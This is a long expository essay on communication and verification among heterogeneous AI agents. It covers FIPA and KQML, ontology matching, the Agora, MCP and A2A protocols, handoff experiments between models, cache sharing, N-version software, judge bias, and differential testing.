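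Although KQML and FIPA's language were both designed to help agents understand each other, the two were incompatible. KQML's "tell" and FIPA's "inform" are both meant to make another agent aware that something is true, but *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) points out that their formal definitions differ. Anyone connecting agents that used different languages therefore had to translate between them.

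A shared ontology also takes work, because it replaces many small mappings with one large agreement that people have to write, adopt and keep current. The Semantic Web, a 2001 proposal to give web pages machine-readable meanings, ran into this problem on a much larger scale. Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* that incentives were the main obstacle. Labelling data was very expensive, and no business model paid for it. By 2006 Tim Berners-Lee, who had helped launch the proposal, conceded with his colleagues that the idea "remains largely unrealised".

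Narrower vocabularies did better. By 2016, more than 31 per cent of web pages carried labels from Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing their content. Shared meanings can evidently spread when the vocabulary is limited, though labelling a page is a much smaller commitment than making an automatic payment.

### Matching vocabularies automatically

Organisations that already have their own ontologies can use a program to find which terms correspond. The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has compared such programs for two decades. It measures precision, which is the share of proposed matches that are correct, and recall, which is the share of correct matches that the program finds. The F-measure combines the two:

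F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025*, report these F-measures:

| Vocabularies to match | Best program | Matching identical names only |
|---|---|---|
| Human and mouse anatomy | 0.941 | 0.766 |
| Organising conferences | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Organising conferences, in two different languages | 0.44 | not given |

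The anatomy result looks close to good enough, though anatomy is an easy case. The published precision and recall imply that the best program proposed 1,485 matches, of which about 73 were wrong, and missed about 105 correct ones. OAEI's *Anatomy* (2025) explains that people had already harmonised the two vocabularies by hand, so simply comparing names finds many of the matches. The best score was unchanged from 2024 (OAEI, 2025).

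The conference vocabularies are a better guide to what the buying group would face, because different people described the same everyday activity in their own ways. The best program at matching them had a precision of 0.62, so 38 of every 100 matches it proposed were wrong, and it missed about a third of the correct matches. A company would need someone to check such a mapping before letting agents make payments based on it.

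All these scores are for matches between one term and one other term, but many real differences are more complicated. For example, one conference vocabulary has a term for an accepted paper, while another has one term for a paper and another for the decision on it. Similarly, in the tax example, one company's amount equals another company's amount plus tax. In the 2025 tests, the only program that attempted these more complicated matches on the standard conference vocabularies got none right. On other vocabularies, where the organisers gave partial credit, no program's F-measure reached 0.6.

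Expert help improves the results if the expert is reliable. The organisers simulated an expert who answered a program's questions about proposed matches for the conference vocabularies. With perfect answers, the F-measure of a program called ALIN rose from 0.665 to 0.79. This took 187 rounds of questions across 21 pairs of vocabularies. When the simulated expert was wrong 30 per cent of the time, ALIN's score fell to 0.574, which is worse than with no expert. Another program, LogMap, gained less from perfect answers but lost almost nothing from wrong ones. A company that asks a clerk to approve a mapping should therefore find out how often the clerk is wrong.

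### Why FIPA's standards did not spread

FIPA's standards had some success. *Augmenting Agent Platforms to Facilitate Conversation Reasoning* (2015) describes both KQML and FIPA-ACL as widely adopted, and many toolkits for building agents supported one or the other. But agents that used these languages stayed mostly in research projects and closed systems, and the open web developed without them. Experts disagree about why.

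Petrova and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that FIPA's design was complex and poorly suited to the web. A web server normally treats each request separately, whereas FIPA's agents had to keep track of long conversations. The other is that the agents of the time were too limited to give companies a good reason to adopt a demanding standard.

Web services, a set of standards for calling programs over the internet, may also have taken FIPA's place. In 2007, agent researchers including Mallya and Suguri wrote that many people already saw Web services as the first choice for this kind of work. The researchers were trying to connect FIPA's agents to Web services, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate how successful Web services were. This explanation fits the complaint about complexity, because companies had a simpler option.

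Amit Chopra, a researcher on agent communication, blames the standards themselves. In a message to a W3C mailing list, he called the semantics of both languages ill-conceived and wrote that FIPA's ready-made conversations covered only a handful of patterns (Chopra, 2025). He was recommending another approach at the time, but agent researchers have long complained about the semantics.

The recent return of interest in agents partly tests these explanations. If weak agents had been the only problem, FIPA's languages should have come back into use once language models made agents more capable. Instead, according to *Coral Protocol* (2025), developers now often prefer plain language or JSON, a simple text format for data. That paper promotes a competing protocol, but Petrova and colleagues also describe the main new protocols as lightweight. Weak agents therefore can't be the whole explanation.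 It remains unclear whether FIPA's design was also to blame, because language models can interpret plain language and may have made formal definitions seem unnecessary.

Agentcities, an experiment that connected agents built to FIPA's standards, suggests that the standards would not have solved the problem of meaning even if everyone had adopted them. Petrova and colleagues report that compliant agents still needed further agreements, made separately, before they could work together. FIPA-ACL could establish that a message was a request to pay an invoice, but the companies would still have had to agree on what "discount" meant.

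## Have language models made translation cheap?

A language model can read an invoice in almost any format, so companies with different systems may no longer seem to need an agreed vocabulary. One company's agent could write that a supplier is taking 20 per cent off a bill of 5,000 dollars, and another's could work out what to enter in its own accounts. Nobody would have to build a mapping between the two systems or revise it when one changed. If a message was unclear, the receiving agent could ask what it meant.

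This optimistic case is partly right. Older programs could act only on fields a programmer had specified, while a language model can handle documents nobody anticipated. But running a model on every message costs far more than running a fixed mapping, and plain language can be ambiguous too. The instruction "take off 20" is no clearer than the field "discount: 20", since either could mean 20 percent or 20 dollars.

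### Versatile, efficient and portable

Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* that no communication protocol can be the most versatile, efficient and portable at once. They call this the Agent Communication Trilemma. A versatile protocol supports many kinds of message, an efficient one needs little computing power and network traffic, and a portable one takes little work to add to a new agent.

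Open banking, in which banks exchange data through a fixed schema, is efficient and portable, but agents can use it only for banking data. Semantic Web ontologies can describe almost anything, but programmers have to build each one into their agents. Plain language is versatile, and it is portable because language models already understand it, but running a model to read and write each message costs money.

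Plain language also leaves more room for error. Marro and colleagues mention an agent that asks for a temperature in Fahrenheit when the other agent's tool returns Celsius. A model has to notice the difference every time, while a programmer can notice it once and write a conversion.

The trilemma is based on examples like these rather than a proof. Marro and colleagues accept that better engineering and hardware will make models cheaper to run. But a simple program that copies a few fields will probably always cost less to run, because it does much less computation.

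### Two agents and a weather forecast

Agora, the protocol that Marro and colleagues designed in response, lets agents switch between plain language and fixed formats. In their smaller demonstration, a tour agent running on Llama 3 405B manages bookings for guided tours of London, and a weather agent running on GPT-4o supplies forecasts. At first the tour agent sends its request for a forecast as an ordinary sentence. The weather agent's model processes the request, looks up the answer in a database and replies with another sentence.

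Once these exchanges become frequent, the tour agent checks whether the weather agent already supports a suitable protocol. If it doesn't, the two models negotiate one. In the demonstration, they agreed that the tour agent would send a location and a date. The weather agent would return the temperature in degrees Celsius, the precipitation in millimetres and one of four words for the conditions: sunny, cloudy, rainy or snowy. The result is a protocol document, a plain-text description with everything an agent needs to follow the protocol.

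Agora identifies each protocol document by its hash, a short string that a standard formula calculates from the text. Changing a single character changes the hash, so an agent can check that it has the right version. No central body has to assign names to protocols. Each message contains its content, the document's hash and at least one address where the receiver can find the document. An agent that has never seen the protocol can download the document and start using the protocol, or reject the message.

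Each agent's model can then write a short program, called a routine, to handle its side of the exchange. After that, the routines exchange forecasts without involving the models. One agent can also use a routine while the other keeps using its model, which makes sense if only one handles many such messages. If a routine fails, the agents return to plain language.

Negotiating the weather protocol and writing the routines cost 4.3 US cents, while an exchange in plain language cost 2 cents on average, so the protocol had recovered its cost by its third use. At that price, a separate protocol for each of the 45 pairs in a buying group of ten companies would cost about two dollars, compared with 225 days of programming in the earlier example. Invoices are more complicated than weather forecasts, but the gap is so large that writing a mapping is probably no longer the main expense.

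Checking the mapping still takes work. Matching hashes show that both agents have the same text, but not that their models interpret it the same way or that the routines follow it. The faulty program in the Mars Climate Orbiter mission had a clear specification but did not follow it. A negotiated format can also be as limited as one that people design. The weather protocol, for instance, has no term for fog.

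### A hundred agents

The larger demonstration had 100 agents. Fifteen were servers that offered services such as taxis and hotel rooms, and 85 were assistants that made requests. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the servers used two kinds of database. After three exchanges of the same type with a server, an assistant looked for an existing protocol, and after five it negotiated a new one. Agents stored the protocol documents in shared databases, so they could reuse protocols that others had negotiated.

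Running the network's models for 1,000 requests cost 7.67 dollars with Agora and 36.23 dollars with only plain language. Plain language still accounted for 54 per cent of the cost with Agora. Checking whether existing protocols were suitable took 22 per cent, writing routines 17 per cent and negotiation only 6 per cent. Agents with little contact sometimes developed similar protocols separately, but they could still communicate because the sender chose which protocol to use.

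The saving depends on repetition, which was common in the demonstration because some assistants sent far more requests than others. Every task also took only one round of communication, and many of the tools were simulated. Marro and colleagues compared costs, so their results don't show whether Agora reduced misunderstandings. The figures reflect 2024 models and prices. Cheaper models would shrink the saving in dollars, although a routine would still avoid most of the cost of running them.

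Companies have since mostly adopted protocols whose formats people set in advance. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) compares nine protocols sampled in 2025 and describes Agora as not ready for production. Of the other eight, only the Agent Network Protocol lets agents negotiate new formats while they are running.

### What MCP and A2A settle

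The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools and data. A program called a server publishes a list of its tools, with a schema for each tool's input. An agent's software reads the list, calls a tool with a standard message and receives a result or a standard error. A supplier could use MCP to open its invoicing system to any customer's agent without building a separate connection for each customer.

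MCP does not define what the tools mean. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, give the example of a flight-booking tool. The schema lists the fields for the agent to fill in, but MCP cannot ensure that the agent and the server use the same definition of what a booking involves.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects agents to one another. Each agent publishes an agent card, a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent can read the card, send a task and follow its progress through standard states such as "working", "completed" and "failed". In the buying group, A2A could define how one agent asks another to check an invoice and how it finds out when the check has finished, but the companies would still have to agree on whether amounts include tax.

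The latest version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) came out on 28 July 2026. Agents and servers no longer have to open a session before they exchange requests. Each request now carries its own protocol version and details of the sender, so any copy of a server can answer it. Developers whose software relied on sessions have to change it, as is typical when a common format is revised. MCP's maintainers now give developers at least twelve months to prepare before removing a feature.

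The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's blog (2026) reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts the figure at more than 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. These numbers show that MCP is popular with developers, but they don't measure how many agents use it, because automated systems often download the same software repeatedly.

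IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025, and A2A reached its first stable version in March 2026. In August 2026, A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. According to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), Huawei's phone assistant uses A2A to hand tasks to agents inside apps, and companies in finance and supply chains also use it.

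The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported more than 150 supporting organisations in April, and the Agentic AI Foundation gave the same round number in August. Both foundations promote the protocol, and a company can support a standard without using it much.

### Support for meaning

Yuan and colleagues compared 18 protocols on three layers, which correspond closely to delivering messages, parsing them and agreeing on their meaning. For the third layer, they looked for three features. Clarification lets an agent ask about an unclear request. Context alignment helps agents keep track of what they both know. Verification checks that an action matches what the sender intended. Most of the protocols handled delivery and parsing fairly well but had little support for these features of the third layer.

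This table combines their assessments of three protocols with the classification by Sander and colleagues, who also placed protocols on the trilemma.

| | MCP | A2A | Agora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connects an agent to | Tools and data | Other agents | Other agents |
| Message formats | Set in advance | Set in advance | Negotiated while running |
| Clarification | Little or none | Yes | Yes |
| Context alignment | Little or none | Yes | Yes |
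| Verification | Little or none | Partial | Yes |
| Place on the trilemma | Efficient and portable | In the middle | Versatile |

Yuan and colleagues based their assessments mainly on specifications, not on tests of how well agents understood each other. They seem harsh on MCP's support for clarification, since an MCP server can ask for a missing detail or a confirmation before it completes a request. Versions before July 2026 had a similar feature.

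A2A's support for clarification may help less than the table suggests. If one agent asks another to book a flight to Springfield, the second can ask which Springfield the traveller means only if it notices that there are several.

When a protocol leaves meaning open, developers have to handle it in prompts or in adapters for particular systems. Yuan and colleagues warn that this creates hidden maintenance work. It can also bring back the need for a separate mapping for each pair of systems.

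Sander and colleagues write that negotiating formats severely reduces the efficiency of protocols like Agora. This is compatible with the 100-agent demonstration, in which Agora cut costs by nearly four fifths, because the two comparisons have different baselines. The demonstration compared Agora with agents that used plain language for every exchange. If people have already agreed on a format, as they have with MCP, negotiating another one adds overhead. Negotiation is therefore most useful for exchanges that happen often but that nobody has standardised.

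For this reason Sander and colleagues doubt that one protocol will replace all the others. They expect several to work together in layers, with MCP handling tools and protocols like Agora handling longer discussions. The Agentic AI Foundation already presents MCP and A2A as separate layers.

### Taking over another agent's work

A specification can't show how much agents lose when they communicate, but experiments on handoffs, in which one agent takes over another's task, give some idea. If differences between models are a major cause of misunderstanding, an agent should find it easier to continue the work of a copy of itself than that of a different model.

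Even handoffs between copies of the same model lose information. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) compared chains of eight agents, each taking over from the one before, with a single agent that kept its memory through eight attempts. The tests used up to 56 artificial worlds and scored agents from 0 to 5. Over the last four attempts, GPT-6 Astra averaged 4.12 in chains and 4.57 as a single agent. The weaker GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 2.40 in chains and 3.07 as a single agent. A full chain of eight got about as far as the single agent had after four attempts.

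In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) tested handoffs within one model and between models. They had an agent running Qwen start 75 programming tasks, interrupted it at 181 points and had another agent finish the work. The new agent ran Qwen, Google's Gemma or Mistral's Devstral. It always received the original task and the partly changed files. In some runs it also received Qwen's full record of its work or a summary of that record.

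| Model that takes over from Qwen | Steps: files only | Steps: full record | Steps: summary | Solved: files only | Solved: full record | Solved: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99 | 41 | 53 | 46% | 52% | 51% |
| Gemma | 49 | 21 | 33 | 43% | 49% | 44% |
| Devstral | 175 | 73 | 123 | 34% | 49% | 44% |

The step counts are medians and include both the agent's actions and the results from its tools. The full record reduced them by 57 to 59 per cent for Qwen, Gemma and Devstral alike, and Devstral gained the most in tasks solved. Qwen's record was evidently useful to models from other developers, without any agreed vocabulary beyond the ordinary language of programming.

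The results for the summaries are less clear. The summaries reduced the number of steps by 46 per cent for Qwen, but by only 33 per cent for Gemma and 30 per cent for Devstral. Qwen may have left out details that another copy of Qwen would guess but a different model would not. But the models also differ in ability and in how many steps they normally take, so the difference is weak evidence of a translation problem. A better test would compare two models of similar ability, with each taking over both its own work and the other's.

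The full record also made the new agent's first prompt much longer, with a median of 87,000 characters compared with about 10,000 for a summary. Even so, agents with the full record processed fewer words in total than agents with only the files, because they spent less time working out what Qwen had done. When KC and Budathoki had each of the three models start the tasks, the full record reduced the number of steps in all nine pairings.

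A full record can also do harm if a weaker model wrote it. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) tested handoffs between cheaper and stronger models from the same company on 500 programming tasks. On tasks that reached a handoff, Claude Opus 4.7 alone solved 79 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5 alone solved 61 per cent. When Haiku started and Opus took over with the full record, they solved 69 per cent at a cost of 1.61 dollars per task, more than twice the cost of using Opus from the start.

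Opus did better when it received Haiku's changes to the files without the record, solving 72 per cent of tasks at about half the cost. The difference was larger for two versions of GPT-5.6. The stronger one, Sol, solved 68 per cent with the record of the weaker one, Luna, and 80 per cent without it. The record helped in the other direction, with Haiku solving 66 per cent of tasks when it had Opus's record and 61 per cent when it had only Opus's changes to the files.

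*AgentBaton* (2026) also found that the best way to hand over work depends on which model is stronger. When a weaker model handed over to a stronger one, putting the record in a separate log file generally worked at least as well as putting it in the prompt, and usually cost much less. When a stronger model handed over to a weaker one, the prompt usually worked better for two of the three stronger models.

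Opus could probably understand Haiku's record. Ganz and colleagues suggest that a stronger model may follow a weaker model's mistakes because they are already in the record. A better translator would not fix this, since it would pass on the mistakes accurately. In the buying group, an agent that takes over a disputed invoice might do better with the original document than with another agent's account of it.

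These programming experiments probably make communication look easier than it would be between companies. The new agent can inspect the files and run tests to check the previous agent's work, but an agent that receives an invoice from another company often has no such test.

### Messages without words

Agents can also communicate without putting their messages into words. When a language model reads a text, it calculates a large set of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) and stores them in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the text again. If one agent passes its cache to another copy of the same model, the second agent can continue as if it had read the text itself.

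Different models can't use each other's caches in this way, because each learns to represent text as numbers differently. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) describes a method that converts one model's cache and combines it with another's. In tests on various tasks and pairs of models, this gave better results than exchanging text and was more efficient.

Someone has to train the converter before two different models can exchange caches, and probably has to retrain it when either model changes. If each converter works in only one direction, ten different models would need 90 of them, while copies of one model need none. Exchanging caches also requires access to a model's internal calculations, which companies that pay to use a model over the internet usually don't have.

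Caches are also large. A small model with 32 layers that stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for each token would need about 131,000 bytes per token. The cache for a 500-token invoice would take up about 65 megabytes, compared with about 2 kilobytes for the text. Sending the cache may be worthwhile between two machines in the same data centre, but less so between companies.

People can't read a cache the way they can a sentence or a completed schema. If the buying group's agents exchanged caches and one of them paid the wrong amount, a clerk could not read what another agent had told it. The group could require a text version of every message, but producing one would use up some of the savings, and the clerk would have to trust that the text matched the cache.

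Combining caches could also make different models less useful as checks on one another. Suppose one model misreads a credit note as an invoice and passes its cache to a second model from another family. The second model might have read the document correctly on its own, but it starts partly from the first model's reading. A company that uses the second model to catch errors would be safer giving both models the original document and comparing their answers.

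## Why are different implementations harder to verify?

Comparing two models' answers about the same document is a useful check only if someone can tell whether the answers agree. This is easy with two copies of an ordinary program, because the same input gives identical outputs and any difference points to a fault. Separately built programs can give different outputs even when neither has a fault, so an engineer who finds a difference has to work out whether it matters.

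### Two correct programs and a limit of 100 dollars

Suppose two programs convert bills from euros to dollars. They must send any bill of 100 dollars or more to a manager and pay smaller ones at once. The first program rounds the exchange rate before multiplying and gets 99.9999 for a bill, while the second rounds afterwards and gets 100.0001. Both figures are accurate enough for practical purposes, but the first program pays the bill and the second sends it to the manager.

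Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, showed that correct programs can produce completely different outputs whenever they base decisions on comparisons between numbers of limited precision, even for a task that seems to have only one right answer. A vote between them may then fail to reach a majority although every program is working properly.

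Ignoring small differences doesn't solve the problem. If both programs round to the nearest cent before applying the limit, 99.9999 and 100.0001 both become 100.00 and the manager sees the bill. But if another bill comes to 99.9949 in one program and 99.9951 in the other, these round to 99.99 and 100.00, and the programs disagree again. A tolerance only moves the point where the answer changes. Any rule that turns an amount into a yes or a no has such a point, and two amounts on either side of it can be arbitrarily close together.

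Such splits are rare when the differences are tiny. If bills are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000 dollars and the two programs always differ by 0.0002 dollars, they will put about one bill in five million on opposite sides of the limit. The buying group might never see one, but a flight computer that made 20 such comparisons a second would make five million in about three days. AI agents split much more often, because their judgements differ by far more than a rounding error. Two agents might score every invoice for fraud from 0 to 100 and hold back those above 70. If the scores are spread evenly and usually differ by 4 points, the agents will split on about 4 per cent of invoices.

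With three or more systems, agreement within a fixed tolerance may not carry over from one pair to the next (Kim, Vouk and McAllister, 1998). If three agents estimate next month's electricity bill at $1,000, $1,040 and $1,080 and the tolerance is $50, the first agrees with the second and the second with the third, but the first and third disagree. The middle estimate could form a majority with either of the others. The problem gets worse as the number of systems grows.

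### Making 27 programs comparable

Knight and Leveson's experiment with student programs reused a missile problem from an earlier study. In that study, programs that did equivalent calculations in a different order had produced slightly different results, and some had seemed to fail when they hadn't. Knight and Leveson therefore required every student to use the same function for all comparisons of real numbers. It considered only the six most significant digits and returned "less", "equal" or "greater".

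Each program also had to output 241 yes-or-no results per test: a 15-by-15 table, a list of 15 and the decision whether to launch. A real interceptor would use only the launch decision. The other 240 were intermediate results that the students had to expose so that the test software could check them for errors.

*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) explains why checking only a program's final decision can miss errors. Suppose a program raises an alarm if any one of several conditions is true. A wrong value for one condition makes no difference as long as another condition is true, so checking the alarm alone would not reveal the error. The missile problem has many steps like this. They also make separate programs fail together, because the same inputs determine when an error becomes visible in each of them.

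This comparability required all the students to divide the problem into the same 15 conditions, combine the conditions in the same way and compare numbers with the same function, so their programs could differ mainly in the geometry. Knight and Leveson later criticized the flight-control experiment at Los Angeles for also limiting how much its programs could differ.

The common function didn't remove every disagreement either. Four of the 27 programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference with unlimited precision, but angles of 0.03 and 0.05 degrees have cosines of 0.99999986 and 0.99999962, which are equal to six digits. Knight and Leveson counted this as a fault, blamed it on a poor understanding of numerical analysis, and found that it caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program.

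When Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents, they supplied the same comparison function and ran into a more awkward case. Two of the conditions hold if an angle is below one threshold or above another, such as below 1 degree or above 359. An angle of 0.99999 degrees measured in one direction is 359.00001 degrees measured in the other. To six digits, 0.99999 is less than 1, so a program that measures in the first direction reports that the condition holds. But 359.00001 equals 359 to six digits, so a program that measures in the other direction reports that it doesn't.

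The reference program measured angles in one direction and some programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro measured them in the other. The experiment counted the resulting differences as failures of the Gemini programs. Ron and colleagues attributed the differences to an ambiguity in the specification, but the 1986 specification expressly allows either direction, so it is hard to call either program wrong. The comparison function was meant to prevent this sort of disagreement, but in these cases it caused it.

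### Where small differences do no harm

Engineers can allow for differences between implementations, as they did in the flap controls of the Airbus A310. The two programs ran on different microprocessors that were not synchronised, so their outputs could hardly have matched exactly at every moment. The system therefore disconnected only when the difference stayed above a threshold for longer than a preset delay. A tighter threshold would have caught smaller errors but also caused more unnecessary disconnections. The designers could accept some of these because backup procedures were in place.

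Bishop describes other systems in which a borderline disagreement is harmless. When a nuclear reactor is at a safety limit, shutting it down and letting it run are both acceptable, and a disagreement only delays the decision until conditions change. The missile programs would get new radar data within moments, so a disagreement would delay a launch by only a few cycles. In Canada's CANDU reactors, two different computer systems trigger separate shutdown mechanisms, so nobody has to compare their outputs.

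Disagreement is more dangerous when each answer is correct by itself but the answers are incompatible. If two trains approach the same junction, a signalling system may stop either one, but all its programs must choose the same train. Voting on each signal separately isn't enough, because the result could combine parts of two valid plans into an invalid one.

Engineers deal with this by adding cross-check points, where the programs compare their values and settle on one before continuing. In the bill example, the two programs would agree on the amount in dollars before either applied the limit. Every cross-check point fixes part of the design for all the programs, and Bishop warns that this could make them less diverse, though he found it unclear by how much. The buying group has an easier option, which is to send a bill to the manager whenever either program flags it for review. A disagreement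 would then take only a little of the manager's time.

### Agreement in different words

AI agents often answer in sentences, which are harder to compare than numbers. "Pay on 3 June" and "pay thirty days after 4 May" share few words but name the same day. "Approve if the goods arrive late" and "approve unless the goods arrive late" differ by one word and mean opposite things. A program that compares only the wording would mark the first pair as different and the second as nearly the same.

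The group could follow Knight and Leveson and require every agent to fill in the same fields, such as type of document, amount, date and action. An ordinary program could then compare the results field by field. This suits invoices, but it works less well for explanations, such as why a supplier's prices have risen. For those, companies usually ask another language model whether two responses agree or which is better, and that model's mistakes can make the check wrong.

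Goel and colleagues, who devised the CAPA measure of shared mistakes, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. They gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions from 14 subjects, once with multiple-choice options and once without. From the multiple-choice answers they calculated how similar each model was to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free responses right or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

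All nine judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Some of this correlation is expected, since good models resemble good judges and also deserve better marks. After Goel and colleagues adjusted for the models' accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. The effect was generally stronger for smaller judges.

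A judge's preference for a related model can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, the Llama model did better, with 51 per cent right against 41 per cent.

Goel and colleagues compare this with interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves. At least some of it has a simpler explanation. A judge without an answer key has to check answers against its own, so it will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. An answer key would fix that but not a bias toward a familiar style, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. As Goel and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment also doesn't show that similarity causes the higher marks, because nobody has a good way to make a model less similar without also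 making it worse. The judges were open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, well behind today's best.

Under either explanation, a judge used to settle disagreements between two different agents may side too often with one that resembles it. A judge from a third company offers limited protection, because judges from different companies shared many errors in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*.

Differences between models also seem to help when one model trains another. Goel and colleagues used small models already tuned for a task to label examples, then trained larger models on those labels. They did this with 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks.

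| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Larger model before training | 75.1% |
| Small model that supplied the labels | 79.2% |
| Larger model trained on the small model's labels | 82.5% |
| Larger model trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The larger models outperformed their teachers, and they gained more on tasks where the two models' mistakes had been less alike. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, though it weakened to −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student. Goel and colleagues also looked at questions that the small model got right and the larger model got wrong even after training on correct labels. When trained on the small model's labels instead, the larger model answered 42 per cent of these correctly, which they interpret as knowledge it learned from its teacher. Some of this may be chance, since two training runs of the same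 model would also differ on some questions. Still, the results fit the common-sense view that a supervisor is most useful when it knows things the student doesn't.

### Beliefs and promises

An auditor may also want to check that an agent is using its communication language properly. FIPA's language allowed an agent to "inform" another only of what it believed to be true. In 1998, Munindar Singh, in *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles*, and Michael Wooldridge, in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, objected that nobody could verify this from outside the agent. If a supplier's agent announces that goods have left the warehouse and they haven't, the agent may have broken the rule or made a mistake, and the message looks the same in both cases.

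Inspecting an agent's internals may not reveal what it believes. Wooldridge argued that there was no systematic way to work out what an arbitrary program believes. An auditor could check an agent that keeps an explicit list of its beliefs, but another agent that does the same job might contain nothing equivalent. A rule about beliefs is therefore especially hard to enforce in a group whose agents are all built differently.

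Singh proposed instead to define messages by the public commitments they create. In a commitment, one party owes something to another, often on a condition. For example, a supplier that says "If you pay 1,000 dollars by Friday, we will ship by Tuesday" must ship by Tuesday if the customer pays on time. Payment and shipping both leave records, so the same check works whichever model the supplier's agent runs and whatever the agent believed. If the money arrives on Thursday and the goods are still in the warehouse the following Wednesday, the supplier has broken its commitment.

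Checks of this kind reveal a promise only after it has been broken, and they can't show whether the agent was dishonest or faulty. The companies also have to agree on what counts as shipping, just as they had to agree on what "deadline" meant.

Language models have revived interest in inspecting a system's internals. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model represents from its internal calculations, and some of their tools aim to detect when a model is stating something it represents as false. Such tools would resolve part of the 1998 objection if they became reliable. But models differ in how they represent text, so a tool fitted to one model usually has to be refitted for another.

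### One audit for every copy

The advantage of identical agents for an auditor is clearest in testing. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent's error rate is below one in 1,000, a company needs about 3,000 random tests without a single error, because an agent with exactly that error rate would pass them all only 5 per cent of the time. If a clerk takes two minutes to check each result, that comes to 100 hours. Five companies with identical agents can share those 100 hours. With five different agents they need 500, plus another 100 each time one of the five suppliers updates its model. Interpretability tools also have to be fitted separately to each different agent. If the agents are identical, a repair has to be written and tested only once, although a bad repair then reaches every company, as the CrowdStrike outage showed.

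The saving depends on the agents being identical. Two agents that run the same model with different prompts or tools can behave differently, and testing one is weak evidence about the other's permissions. Any gap in a shared audit also affects every agent it covers. If the 3,000 tests include no credit notes without a minus sign, all five agents will pass and then misread the next such note.

Copies can be checked against one another to some extent if each gets a slightly different input, changed in a way that shouldn't affect the answer. Paul Ammann and John Knight proposed this method, called data diversity, in a paper included in Knight (1987), *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*. They tried it on faulty programs from the missile experiment. Whenever a program failed, they moved each radar point a tiny distance and ran the program again. Larger moves made a second failure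 less likely, but some faults were much easier to avoid this way than others.

The group could do something similar by giving its agent the same invoice twice, with the lines in a different order. If the agent reads the two versions differently, at least one reading is wrong. A credit note without a minus sign would still lack one however its lines were ordered, so this check would probably miss the error that matters most here. Copies with altered inputs can also produce results on different sides of a limit, so they too have the consistent comparison problem.

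### Disagreement as a test

Engineers can also use disagreements between implementations to find bugs. In differential testing, also called back-to-back testing, they run several implementations on the same inputs and investigate every difference in their outputs. They don't have to work out the right answers in advance, which is often the most expensive part of testing.

Bishop reports on a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program for a nuclear reactor's protection system. A later study found 31 of the 33 known faults by comparing early versions of the three programs with each other. Researchers found the other two by comparing the programs with later, corrected versions. One was a small error within the permitted tolerance, and the other may not have been a fault. The comparison also exposed a fault in the supposedly perfect final programs, which the acceptance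 test had missed because of a mistake in the test itself.

Two other studies found smaller shares, 18 of 27 faults in programs from the missile experiment and 123 of 270 in another set. Even so, differential testing did as well as more laborious methods in those studies. Bishop suggests that the shares differ partly because the researchers handled disagreements between programs differently. In the reactor study, they examined all three programs. In the other two, they counted a fault as found only if the majority was right, so two programs with the same fault could outvote the correct third one and the fault would stay hidden.

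If 18 of the coding agents' 48 programs failed on the block of 419 inputs, as the published averages suggest, a majority vote would give the wrong answer on those inputs in 5,406 of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs, or 31 per cent. In 4,590 of those 5,406 groups, the third program would disagree with the other two, so investigating every disagreement would reveal the fault in 85 per cent of the cases where a vote would hide it. Only about one input in 2,400 belongs to this block, so 200 acceptance tests would usually miss the fault, but an automatic comparison of two programs could check millions of inputs.

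The best-known success in finding bugs by comparing implementations involves compilers, the programs that turn source code into instructions a computer can run. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues generated random C programs, translated each with several compilers and compared what the translated programs did. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the compilers' developers, and wrote that they had never seen two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output on one of these tests. This result is much more encouraging than Knight and Leveson's, perhaps because many compiler bugs are in optimisations that each team designs for itself, whereas Knight and Leveson's students were all solving the same geometry problems.

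Agreement between implementations is still weak evidence that they are right. Knight and Leveson criticised engineers who had proposed to accept an output as correct whenever two programs agreed on it, because a fault shared by both programs would pass every such test. All the implementations can also follow a mistaken specification.

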